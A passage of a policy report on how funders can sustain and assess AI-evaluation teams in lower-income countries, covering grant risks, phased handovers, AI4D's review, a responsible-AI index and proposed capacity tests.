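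A host can also lose its access mid-grant. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), researchers who test for harmful behaviour are not exempt from its usage policy, and the company acts against accounts whose prompts break the rules too often. A fraud test consists largely of such prompts. Anthropic can exempt close collaborators of its staff through an internal process, but few hosts in lower-income countries are likely to have such a contact. Researchers must also make a special request to use certain retired models, for which the company charges its standard price. A host should therefore save every answer in full while it has access, since it may be unable to produce the answers again.

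Companies announced more support in 2026. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). This could help a team write code and reports, but running the test requires an account that lets a program send hundreds of prompts. Microsoft's LINGUA Africa, a scheme for African-language projects, is closer to what hosts need. The suggested award is up to $100,000 in cash and the same again in computing credits for building models, benchmarks or tools. A host that spends the credits first can keep the cash for later.

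Adan and colleagues found no research programme at Cassava Technologies, an African data-centre company, but it does support researchers. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced in November that Cassava would provide computing to several of the foundation's grantees, who work in eight African countries. ITWeb Africa's *AISCA launches to close Africa's AI compute gap* reports that Cassava also provided the first funding for a new foundation for computing and skills. A local supplier gives hosts another option, though they would still depend on one company's goodwill.

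The safest arrangement is for the grant to include enough cash to test every model fully once a year, with credits used only for extra experiments. If the credits expire, the host loses those experiments but can still run the regular test. Another useful precaution is to make a smaller version of the test that is cheaper to run. Masakhane did this with AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages and relied on credits from two companies. The smaller version is called AfroBench-Lite.

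### What happened when funding stopped

FAIR Forward describes a public-sector AI application that its technical provider kept maintaining for free after the contract ended. This lasted while people most needed the application, and then the system shut down in a disorderly way. In several of its projects, neither FAIR Forward nor the public partner had a sound plan for running and maintaining the system. The provider's free maintenance may have made things worse by hiding the lack of a plan until nobody had time to make one.

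When FAIR Forward bought a soil-monitoring model for a partner country, it wanted an open-source one so that others could maintain it whatever happened to the supplier's contract or finances. Under German procurement law, officials may at first see such a requirement as restricting the market, so FAIR Forward advises buyers to justify it by the needs of the project. Open code lets others take over maintenance, but they still need funding.

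The closure of the American aid agency USAID in July 2025 was much more sudden. *How AI can help development organisations learn* (Roll and Moore, 2026) describes an AI system trained on about 100,000 of the agency's evaluation reports. Staff could ask it what six decades of projects had found on a subject and get an answer in minutes instead of months. When the agency closed, the team spent its last weeks of access extracting the main lessons from the reports. One was that aid projects should quickly build their solutions into local institutions, so that the solutions keep working after the funding ends. Moore founded the company that built the system, so her account of its value is not independent, but the closure clearly ended its intended use.

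A University of Pennsylvania group lost funding for several projects, leaving its early-career researchers looking for jobs. The group had built a tool that used dozens of machine-learning models to track media coverage in more than 60 countries. WHYY's *Penn researchers worked on USAID contracts for years* reports that the group had to withdraw job offers. If a well-known American university could not protect such a team, a small lab in a poorer country would have had even less chance. In Times Higher Education's *Are the US’ international funding cuts another nail in the SDGs’ coffin?*, a researcher in South Africa described all research groups as being in "survival mode", with grant applications taking priority over papers.

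Work is most at risk when one funder pays for nearly all of it. Dzawu, Nyambura and Onu reported for Bloomberg, in *Africa startups to seek new backers*, that Oko Finance, which insures farmers, earned almost 75 per cent of its revenue from USAID and let 126 contract workers go in Mali. AI4D's computing project was better protected. FCDO records that USAID agreed, alongside the Gates Foundation, to help pay for a computing initiative before the US government restructured the agency. The initiative went ahead without USAID. It appears to be the one described in the University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026), which sets out plans for the largest cluster of AI chips at any African university.

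Digital Innovation for Development in Africa (DIDA), a British programme, gave £3 million to 24 research networks for a year from spring 2020, with up to £19 million to follow for six to eight full projects. In February 2021 the government cut its aid budget from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of national income, and the second stage never happened. According to *GCRF Digital Innovation for Development in Africa programme*, a review by UKRI, the public research funder that ran DIDA, many teams' main product from the first year was to be a proposal for the second stage. They lost momentum, spent time finding other uses for the money and had to repair relations with their partners.

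Eleven of the 24 networks later reported further funding, including £3 million from Britain's health research institute for a network on medical diagnostics. The second stage would have funded at most eight projects. However, the new awards varied greatly in size, and the five that UKRI describes in detail total £6 million to £7 million, about a third of what the second stage could have provided. Only two of the 24 networks had leaders at African institutions, so a large share of the new money may have gone to Britain first.

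Even if the government had kept its promise, at least 16 of the programme's 24 networks would have had to find money elsewhere after one year, because they were competing for only six to eight grants. A funder that plans a competition like this should give unsuccessful teams a few months of funding to wind down and ask every team for a first-year product that is useful even if the team gets no second year.

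The Responsible AI Lab in Ghana shows how a host can win the next grant. It won €1.03 million from the French embassy, about three times its first AI4D grant, after building a visible record. The lab had produced three of the six datasets that AI4D's grantees made in the programme's first year, its datasets accounted for all 513 downloads that FCDO counted, and its lead researcher had contributed to Ghana's AI strategy.

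The lab is probably an exception. FCDO reports £950,000 of extra funding for AI4D-supported innovations that year, and the French grant is worth about nine-tenths of that. The money is for AI in agriculture, health, energy and education as well as responsible AI, so it may keep the same people employed but move them away from testing. A host that wants to continue its tests should include them as a separate cost in each new proposal, even when the funder is mainly interested in agriculture.

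### A five-year handover

A funder can make the end of a grant less abrupt by reducing its share of the budget each year. For example, it might pay all of a team's £300,000 annual cost in the first year and 20 per cent in the last.

| Year | Outside share | Funder pays | Host must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | £300,000 | £0 |
| 2 | 80% | £240,000 | £60,000 |
| 3 | 60% | £180,000 | £120,000 |
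| 4 | 40% | £120,000 | £180,000 |
| 5 | 20% | £60,000 | £240,000 |
| Total, years 1 to 5 | 60% | £900,000 | £600,000 |
| 6 and after | 0% | £0 | £300,000 a year |

The host must find £600,000 over the five years and £300,000 a year after that. If costs rise by 5 per cent a year, it must find about £695,000 over the five years and about £383,000 in the sixth.

The funder could spend the same £900,000 by covering all costs for three years and then leaving. The host would still need £600,000 to reach the end of year five, but its first bill would be £300,000 in year four. With a gradual withdrawal, the host's first bill is £60,000 in year two. If it can't find that amount, the partners learn this with four years still to go and can shrink the team or look for another institution to host it.

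The partners should agree what counts as the host's share of the costs. Universities often offer office space or part of a professor's time, which are useful but don't pay an engineer's salary. A grant from another foreign donor would cover the salary but only postpone the handover. The budget should therefore list local cash, other donors' money and in-kind contributions separately.

The host could also plan for a smaller permanent team. A two-language testing team needs 3.7 posts, which would cost about £58,000 a year at the Philippine non-profit's rate. Most of a £300,000 budget must therefore go on other things, such as higher salaries, more trainees, new data, equipment and travel. If the host can hire at that rate and allows £32,000 for model fees, storage and administration, it can keep testing for about £90,000 a year. A ministry may well agree to that amount even if it refuses £300,000.

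The host should take the core posts onto its payroll first. In year two, its £60,000 would just cover them. The funder's last payments would then go to things the host can stop without losing the test, such as workshops, travel and extra languages. Many budgets do the reverse because funders like to see their money employing researchers, so the host pays for rooms and catering and loses the researchers when the grant ends.

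### Who could pay afterwards

The state is the most natural funder of tests that help a regulator do its job. It can create permanent posts, and £90,000 is a small sum even for many poor governments. But officials have to request the money well before they need it. A host that wants public funding in year three should make its case in year one or two, with a test result that a minister or regulator has already used. A government may also be slow to fund a team that criticises government systems. A university post paid from the general education budget protects the tester better than a yearly contract with the ministry whose system is being tested.

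If banks and software companies paid £15,000 for each test, the full £300,000 team would need 20 customers a year to live on fees. That is more than the number of published independent audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard found from a decade in poorer regions. Some clients keep their audits private, so the market is larger than that, but it would still have to grow a great deal. The £90,000 core would need six customers a year, which is conceivable if a regulator requires tests before banks use AI agents. The regulator should then collect the fees and choose the tester, because a company that picks and pays its own tester will prefer a lenient one.

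Several countries could share a team. Velasco and colleagues see shared regional computing as a possible middle way between renting from foreign companies and building a national data centre. They also suggest that no contributor to an international fund should hold more than 20 per cent of the votes, which implies at least five members. Five countries could each pay £60,000 for the £300,000 team. If one left, the others would each have to pay £75,000 or cut the work. The engineers and the platform are easy to share, but each country would still need its own language experts and someone to take the results to its regulators.

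An endowment pays for work out of investment income. At a spending rate of 4 per cent a year, a team costing £300,000 a year needs an endowment of £7.5 million, which would pay the team directly for 25 years. Even the £90,000 core needs £2.25 million. Few funders will tie up that much for one small host, and doing so would be unwise when nobody knows what AI testing will involve in 2040. An endowment makes more sense for an organisation that supports many hosts. Velasco and colleagues mention Current AI, a coalition of governments, foundations and companies that began with a $400 million endowment for public goods such as datasets and open-source tools. At 4 per cent, that would produce $16 million a year, which could fund about 40 such teams if the coalition counted repeated testing as a public good.

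Until local money is available, long core grants are the most realistic option. A core grant pays for an institution's basic staff and running costs and leaves it to choose its projects. Velasco and colleagues recommend funding rounds of three to five years and a reserve equal to 12 months of planned spending. A full year's reserve for one host would cost £300,000, a third of the funder's total contribution in the example. A reserve of £75,000 would pay the team for three months, long enough to save the files, finish a round and give staff proper notice. The funder should let the host keep the reserve, since many grant agreements require hosts to return unspent money.

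### Core grants or short projects

Short projects have some advantages. The funder can change direction when the technology does, which matters in a field that moved from testing chatbots to testing agents within a year. It can compare what each grant produced and stop paying for weak work without closing an institution. Governments also find it hard to promise money beyond their budget periods, and DIDA shows that a longer plan offers little protection when the budget falls.

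Project money can produce good evaluations, and Adan and colleagues consider the work of Sunbird and Lelapa high in quality. But they object that such funding doesn't provide a permanent team or the ability to follow models from one version to the next. They say that all twelve of their African projects ran on time-limited resources. This slightly overstates the case, since SAfriSenti used its universities' own computers and had no dedicated grant. But it depended on volunteers, who are even harder to keep than a grant. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, combined five short-term sources of money, data or computing, and its organisers had to apply for each one separately.

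There is little direct evidence that core funding works better than project grants, and nobody seems to have compared two similar testing teams with different kinds of grant. The argument for core funding is that repeated testing needs an engineer in place when a new model appears, and a team that must apply for money before each round will often be writing the application when it should be testing.

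The two kinds of funding can support different parts of the work. In the £300,000 example, a funder could commit £90,000 a year for five years to the core posts, the accounts and two rounds of the main test. It could offer the remaining £210,000 through one- or two-year projects, such as a new language or an audit of a welfare system. If a project fails, the funder can drop it and still keep the team. To keep the core accountable, the funder could review it in year three and give a year's notice if it decides to stop. The funder should tell the host in advance what would justify stopping, such as missing three test rounds in a row or refusing to publish its methods.

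A host with no working team shouldn't get a core grant yet, because the money would go to posts it can't fill. A small first project would reveal that problem at much lower cost. Core funding makes sense once the host's own staff have run a test, and preferably repeated one.

### When to close

Some evaluation work should end. A regulator that wanted to know whether chatbots gave false voting information before an election may not need the team afterwards. A test should also end if another institute covers the same harm in the same languages, or if no regulator, company or journalist has used the results after two rounds. Velasco and colleagues warn that AI spending in poor countries can take money from health, education and basic infrastructure, and that waiting can be cheaper because technology costs usually fall. A ministry that declines to take over a £90,000 test may reasonably prefer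 to spend the money on clinics.

FAIR Forward's application had free maintenance for as long as people most needed it, so closing it may have been right, but it was closed badly. An orderly closure needs a date, a little money and a person whose job includes managing it. In the £300,000 example, £15,000 set aside from the first year would pay an engineer and an administrator for several months at local rates.

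Before the last salary payment, they should:

- tell everyone who uses the results when the team will stop updating them;
- publish the final scores with the exact model versions and test dates;
- store the tasks, scoring rules and hand-scored answers in a university archive, with restricted access so that developers can't train models on them;
- delete personal data that the host no longer has permission to keep;
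- move the accounts to a successor or close them, so that nobody goes on paying for them.

The archive needs a named contact who will let other teams reuse the files. If a team needs the election test again in five years, it can start with the old tasks and spend its first month checking which rumours have changed.

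## Testing whether capacity was built

A year after a grant ends, a funder could look for three kinds of result from a host that tested chatbots for mobile-money fraud. Outputs are what the grant paid for directly, such as ten trained staff, a workshop and a paper. Outcomes are changes elsewhere, such as a regulator now restricting what messages banks' AI agents can send. Capacity means the host can test the next model with its own staff. Any of these can happen without the others. A foreign contractor's report could have persuaded the regulator, and a skilled local team may have found nobody willing to act on its results.

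Most programmes report outputs, because they can count them within a year.

### AI4D's first-year score

AI4D received an A+ for its first year, which means that it moderately exceeded expectations on the scale used by FCDO, the British aid ministry. FCDO has 23 output indicators for the programme and set first-year targets for 13 of them. All 13 are counts, and AI4D met or beat every target. The table shows seven of these indicators.

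| Indicator | Target | Result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers included in research | 20 | 66 | Officials took part, though one person may count several times |
| Events supported | 10 | 27 | The programme was busy |
| Times others sought out or cited African institutions' expertise | 20 | 67 | The hosts have a reputation |
| Policies and regulations informed by AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 | Grantees contributed to the drafting |
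| Working papers and conference proceedings | 10 | 19 | Researchers were writing |
| New or updated datasets | 3 | 6 | Grantees can make datasets, and one lab made half of them |
| Graduate students supported | 10 | 19 | People were in training |

The research score has the weakest support. The output is meant to produce "high-quality" evidence on AI governance and makes up 23 per cent of the total, but its A+ is based entirely on a count of 19 working papers and conference proceedings. IDRC has a method for rating research, Research Quality Plus, which covers scientific rigour and the context of the work. It had not rated any of the papers by the time of the review because most came out late in the year. That justified waiting to rate them, but it would also have justified leaving the output unscored, as FCDO did with the output on scaling up innovations. The innovation output, worth another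 18 per cent, is based on a count of 57 health projects against a target of 47, so two counts decide 41 per cent of the overall score.

Beating a target by a factor of two or three can mean that the work was excellent or that the target was too low. FCDO leans towards low targets as the explanation for the papers and events, and recommends more realistic milestones.

The outcome figures of 1,100 people reached and £950,000 of extra funding match their targets exactly. These matches are uninformative because the first year's figures were meant to set the baselines. FCDO also moved two indicators, on policies informed by AI4D and on demand for grantees' expertise, from the policy outcome to an output. There is a case for this, since the programme now has to report on them every year as its own work. But the change also added two favourable counts to the annual score and left a country index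 as the only measure of the policy outcome.

FCDO's own programme lead and programme manager led the review, and their team's portfolio lead checked it. This is common for annual reviews, so the review is a management report rather than an independent evaluation. It is useful for showing that the programme started quickly, that governments want advice from the hosts, and that the lab in Ghana can produce datasets and win its own grants. However, none of the 23 indicators would show whether a lab could carry on after IDRC left.

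IDRC's *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023) invited bids for an outside evaluation of the first phase in January 2023. In early 2024, IDRC commissioned the consultancy Genesis Analytics to assess the phase and help design the next. The second phase began in April 2024, so the consultants had a few months at most to influence its initial design. FCDO credits them with the coordination grants and with a change to the innovation networks, which now do research as well as supporting innovators. According to FCDO's summary, the evaluation describes AI4D as an early investor in African AI and a champion of ethical use. These findings concern the funder's role. Assessing capacity would require evidence about the first-phase labs, such as how many had run a project without outside help.

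### A country index as the measure of success

FCDO will measure the policy outcome using the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries out of 100 on their AI policies and how fully they implement them. It will count how many countries in Africa and Asia improved their score between the first edition in 2024 and the second in July 2026. It expects to report a positive result in its 2026/27 review.

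A programme that looks for a rise in its country's AI index score will almost certainly find one. The ICIR's *Nigeria tops Africa's AI ranking* carries a statement from the Nigerian minister's office that the country rose from 80th place with 7.21 points to 38th with 45.93. But much of the rise probably comes from changes in the index itself. The 2024 edition covered 138 countries, so 58 of them ranked below Nigeria and can't have scored more than 7.21. In 2026 Africa had the lowest average of any region, at 22, which is still about three times Nigeria's old score.

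The designers had changed their method between editions. ICTworks' *10 Takeaways* (2024) describes a first edition with 19 themes in three dimensions, covering government frameworks, government actions and the work of groups outside government. The second has five dimensions and covers AI policy, civil society and "enabling conditions". The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) explains that the center updated the framework after consulting regional experts. The new version may well be better, but a country's score can now rise even if the country has done nothing. Ranks are a little safer than scores, since the same method applies to every country within an edition.

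Some of the change is real. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's announcement of the results, the average number of the index's topics that national frameworks cover rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the global North. The center presents these as increases of 88 and 35 per cent, but the gap between the two groups grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

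Crediting AI4D with the improvement is even harder. The index covers evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, which includes more than five months before the programme's second phase began. Six African countries scored above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. Nigeria, the highest, still had no working AI4D lab in April 2025, while Senegal and South Africa, where AI4D has both labs and policy hubs, are not among the six. AI4D may still have had an effect, because Senegal and South Africa might have scored lower without it. FCDO could get a better answer by comparing changes in AI4D's countries with changes elsewhere, using only the questions that appeared in both editions.

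AI4D pays the center both to produce the index and to run the African Observatory on Responsible AI, whose work includes improving the policies that the index scores. So the center measures an outcome that it is also paid to bring about. As precautions, it has hired a separate researcher in each of the 135 countries, promised to release the evidence as open data, and been blunt about Africa's results. Even so, somebody without an AI4D grant should do the calculation for FCDO's review.

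A more basic limitation of the index, for a programme that wants local AI testing, is that a country could move up the table for years without employing anyone who can test a model. Kenya ranks third in Africa with 39.53 points, while its safety institute is still a proposal.

### Institutions that only look capable

The second edition's most useful change is separating having a framework from carrying it out. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the global South. In Africa, the rate was about 66 per cent for frameworks on labour and skills but only 20 per cent for those on ethics and sustainability, the area with the widest coverage. Of 170 African cases, 21 per cent (about 36) are legally binding.

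*Looking Like a State* (2013), by the development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for institutions adopting the form of capable ones without the function. "Mimicry" comes from biology, where it describes cases such as a harmless snake with the colours of a venomous one. "Isomorphism" comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who used it in 1983 for the way organisations in the same field grow alike, because funders require it, because they copy one another when they are unsure what to do, or because their staff have the same professional training.

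According to this argument, a ministry that reforms its procedures to match international practice gains money and approval at once, while doing the work better takes years, upsets people and is hard to show to a visitor. When donors reward the visible reform, copying is the sensible strategy even for honest officials, and an organisation that concentrates on improving its work may lose out to one that concentrates on paperwork. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews also warn of "premature load bearing", in which donors mistake the new procedures for real capability and give the institution tasks it can't yet do. The institution then fails and is discredited.

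An experiment with nurses in the Indian state of Rajasthan shows that a scheme can keep running after it has stopped working. Nurses at government clinics were often absent, so a non-profit recorded their attendance and the health administration agreed to cut the pay of the worst offenders. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster (2008) found that the scheme worked very well at first, so reviewers would have judged it a success after six months. But the administration then let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and within about a year and a half the scheme had no effect on attendance.

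Within a few months, a new AI safety institute can have a name, a website, a strategy, a seat in the international network and a signed declaration with an AI company. It takes much longer to find an engineer who notices that a test has gone wrong, or a minister who will delay a popular product because of a test result. The quick achievements are the easiest for a funder in London or Ottawa to see. In its digital strategy, for example, Britain promises to create or scale at least 8 responsible-AI labs at African universities by 2030, as Vota notes. By April 2025 FCDO was already supporting ten, eight of them set up, and so had reached the target number five years early.

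The simplest way to test whether an institute has built capacity is to ask which model or system it last found unsafe, and what happened next. An institute that has no answer after three years has probably copied the form of a safety institute without gaining the capacity to do the work.

Kenya is an odd case because its function came first, with testers who had skill but no legal institution behind them.

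There is a case for setting up an institute before it has technical capacity. It needs legal status before it can hire, hold a cloud account or demand documents from a company. A public mandate, even one the institute can't yet fulfil, also gives journalists and opposition politicians something to hold the government to. There is some historical support for this approach. Eleanor Westney's *Imitation and Innovation* (1987) describes how Japan in the late nineteenth century modelled its police on France's and its post office on Britain's, then adapted both into organisations that worked. Britain launched its own AI safety institute in November 2023, and the institute published results from tests of leading models the following May.

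Both examples had advantages that most new institutes lack. Japan's government wanted the police and the post for its own purposes and paid for them itself. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million and recruited experienced researchers from AI companies. These organisations came to do the jobs they were set up for where somebody powerful needed those jobs done.

Nairametrics' *Nigeria tops Africa in Global Responsible AI Index, ranks 38th worldwide* (2026) reports that five African countries (Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya and Morocco) introduced AI safety and security frameworks between the index's two editions. In some of them, the framework may become the legal basis for a testing team. A funder can reasonably support a framework for a year or two on that hope, as long as it sets a date for checking whether the framework has led to actual testing.

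### How African medical laboratories measured progress

Medical laboratories in Africa had a similar problem. Donors had paid for a lot of equipment and training, mostly for HIV, but few laboratories could prove that their results were reliable. Lee Schroeder and Timothy Amukele (2014) counted 380 laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa accredited to international quality standards. South Africa had 91 per cent of them, and 37 of the 49 countries had none.

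Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation, or SLMTA, began in 2009 with American support. Laboratory managers attend three workshops over a year or more. Between workshops they fix specific problems in their own laboratories, such as lost samples or slow results, with help from visiting mentors. Auditors score each laboratory at the start and the end on a checklist from the World Health Organization's African office. A laboratory needs 55 per cent for one star and 95 per cent for five, the top level on the way to accreditation.

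Katy Yao and Elizabeth Luman (2014) collected the results from the programme's first four years. In the 302 laboratories that had finished, the average score rose from 39 per cent to 64 per cent. More than four-fifths had started without a star, and about a third still had none at the end. These results are much better evidence than a count of workshops, because the auditors looked at how the laboratories worked and used the same checklist before and after the programme.

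This still does not show that SLMTA caused the gain, because there was no comparison group of similar laboratories without the programme. Governments and donors were improving laboratories in other ways in the same years, and managers who know the checklist can prepare specifically for an audit.

Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo and colleagues (2016) reported on later audits of 159 laboratories, carried out by certified auditors between May 2013 and March 2015. The average score was 69 per cent, and only 1 per cent of the laboratories reached five stars. They scored lowest on internal audits and corrective action, averaging below 50 per cent on each. Many had the procedures but were poor at finding and correcting their own mistakes, as one would expect if they had adopted the procedures before they could use them well. These audits were not a follow-up of the 302 laboratories, so they can't show whether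 individual laboratories slipped back.

The programme also produced a measure of a country's ability to do the training itself. Edwin Shumba and colleagues (2014) estimated that in Zimbabwe, foreign facilitators would cost about $58,000 for each group of 12 laboratories. Training 20 local facilitators would cost $86,000 once, and each group would then cost $15,000. Both approaches would cost $116,000 in total for two groups, and using local facilitators would be cheaper from the third group onwards.

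Medical laboratories have another check that AI testing lacks, called proficiency testing. An outside body sends a laboratory samples whose contents the body knows and compares the laboratory's answers with the truth. This can show that a laboratory gets HIV tests wrong even when an audit has found that it has a procedure for them.

### A repeat evaluation without outside help

AI funders could combine the two by asking a host to run a fresh evaluation alone and then checking the work. For the Kenyan fraud test, with its 40 tasks, the rules could be:

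- An assessor picks a model that came out after the host's last round of testing, and announces it on the day the clock starts.
- Only people on the host's payroll do the work. The assessor chooses which of the host's two engineers leads it, so that the result doesn't depend on one star employee.
- The host reruns its 40 tasks and writes ten new ones about frauds that have appeared since the last round.
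- It uses its own accounts and delivers a report within 20 working days.
- Outside speakers of the languages check the scoring blind.

Ten new tasks are needed because rerunning an old script shows little except that it still works. Running 50 tasks three times in each of two languages produces 300 answers. At five minutes per answer, each of the host's two scorers would need 25 hours to score them all, which fits easily into 20 working days. Based on the earlier estimates for pay and model fees, the round would cost about $2,700.

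For the blind check, two speakers of the language from another institution score the same random 100 of the 300 answers, using the host's written rule and without seeing its verdicts. If the two outsiders agree with each other on 85 answers and the host agrees with each of them on about 82, the host's scoring is about as consistent as theirs. If the host agrees with them on only 60, its scorers were careless or its rule was unclear. The outsiders should not substitute their own rule, because the check tests whether the host can apply its own judgement reliably.

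The assessor can also run a form of proficiency testing by sending the host 60 prepared answers to grade, 30 of which clearly fail under the host's rule. A host that catches 27 of the 30 has a catch rate of 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 97 per cent. This is too imprecise to rank hosts, but it would reveal a host that passes answers that include a warning and then help with fraud anyway.

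The host should take the test before the first payment, at the end of the grant and a year after that. Without the first round, a funder could take credit for a lab that was already good. The last round is the best test of whether the capacity lasts, because by then the mentors have left, the credits have expired and the best engineer has had a year to find another job. The three rounds would cost about $8,100 plus the outsiders' fees, which is small compared with a grant of several hundred thousand dollars.

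If the funder pays for the whole final round, the test no longer shows whether the host can keep going on its own. But with no funding, a capable team might fail because it lacks a few hundred dollars for model fees. The funder could set aside money for those fees from the original grant but pay no salaries. A host whose staff are still in post will be able to run the round, and the report can record who now pays them.

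AI agents make the rules for the test harder to write, because they can do much of the engineering and banning them would test an outdated way of working. The host should therefore use the tools it normally uses. After the report arrives, the assessor can pick three strange results from the logs and ask the lead engineer to explain them without preparation. An engineer who only forwarded an agent's report can't explain, for example, why the model's tool call failed in Swahili or why two scorers disagreed.

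### Finding out whether the programme made the difference

If a host fails at the start and passes at the end, the grant might be the reason, but better agents could also have made testing easier for everyone. A funder with several hosts can separate these explanations by staggering their start dates.

A funder could choose 12 suitable hosts and draw lots to decide which four start in each of three years. All 12 would take the test before anyone starts and at the end of every year. In this illustration, no host passes at first. After one year, 3 of the 4 funded hosts pass, and so do 2 of the 8 still waiting. The pass rate rose by 75 percentage points among the funded hosts and by 25 among the waiting hosts, so 50 points is a better estimate of the programme's effect than the 75 a funder would claim by looking only at its own hosts.

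Twelve hosts is a very small sample, though. If the programme did nothing and five hosts were going to pass anyway, the lottery would put three or more of them in the first group about 15 per cent of the time. The second year gives a better comparison, with eight funded hosts and four waiting ones. Recording how many tasks each host completed and how accurately it scored them also gives more information than a pass or fail.

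A funder that can't afford 12 grants at once, or fears overwhelming the hosts, must make some of them wait. It can draw lots among hosts that have met the minimum standard to decide which start first, though some funders will dislike this because they would rather begin with the strongest applicants. AI4D also started its labs at different times, but it chose the early ones in competitive calls, so a comparison with later labs would partly measure how strong they were to begin with. A lottery avoids this problem. The waiting hosts need a fixed start date and payment for taking the tests, or they will drop out of the comparison.

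Movement of staff or knowledge between funded and waiting labs can distort the results in either direction. If a funded lab hires an engineer away from a waiting lab, the funded lab's score rises and the waiting lab's falls, so the programme looks effective even though the country has no more testers than before. If the funded lab shares its tasks and runs an open workshop, the waiting labs improve and the programme looks less effective than it is. The assessor should ask where new staff came from and which labs have worked together.

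Staggering the grants also can't show whether capacity lasts, which is the most important question. If each grant runs for three years, the first group takes its final test at the end of year four. By then every host has received money, so there is no unfunded group to compare it with. A funder could leave a few hosts unfunded throughout, but they would have little reason to keep taking tests. It is more realistic to compare each host's final results with its own earlier ones, and to treat a fall as a warning rather than proof that the programme failed.

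### What the test would miss

A host institution may pass the test and still be evaluating the wrong things. The assessor can check that a new fraud task is well made, but people who know the country must decide whether testing for fraud mattered more than, say, examining a welfare system that wrongly cuts off payments. The test also doesn't measure access, so a host can pass even if it has no way to see a ministry's algorithm.

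A capacity test does not show whether anyone uses the institution's results. A regulator may ignore a perfect report, so a funder should separately record who received each result and what they did with it. A failing score would not mean that the money was wasted, because an engineer who left the lab may now be doing the same work at the central bank. Tracing former staff is slow but would show whether the country gained capacity even though the host institution lost it.

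Some hosts shouldn't take this test. A small regulator may sensibly buy its evaluations, in which case it needs to be able to tell a good one from a bad one. The assessor could give its staff two reports on the same chatbot, one sound and one with planted faults, such as counting tool failures as refusals or relying on an automated judge that nobody had checked against human judgments. The staff would have a week to decide which report they would rely on and list what they would ask the contractor to redo.
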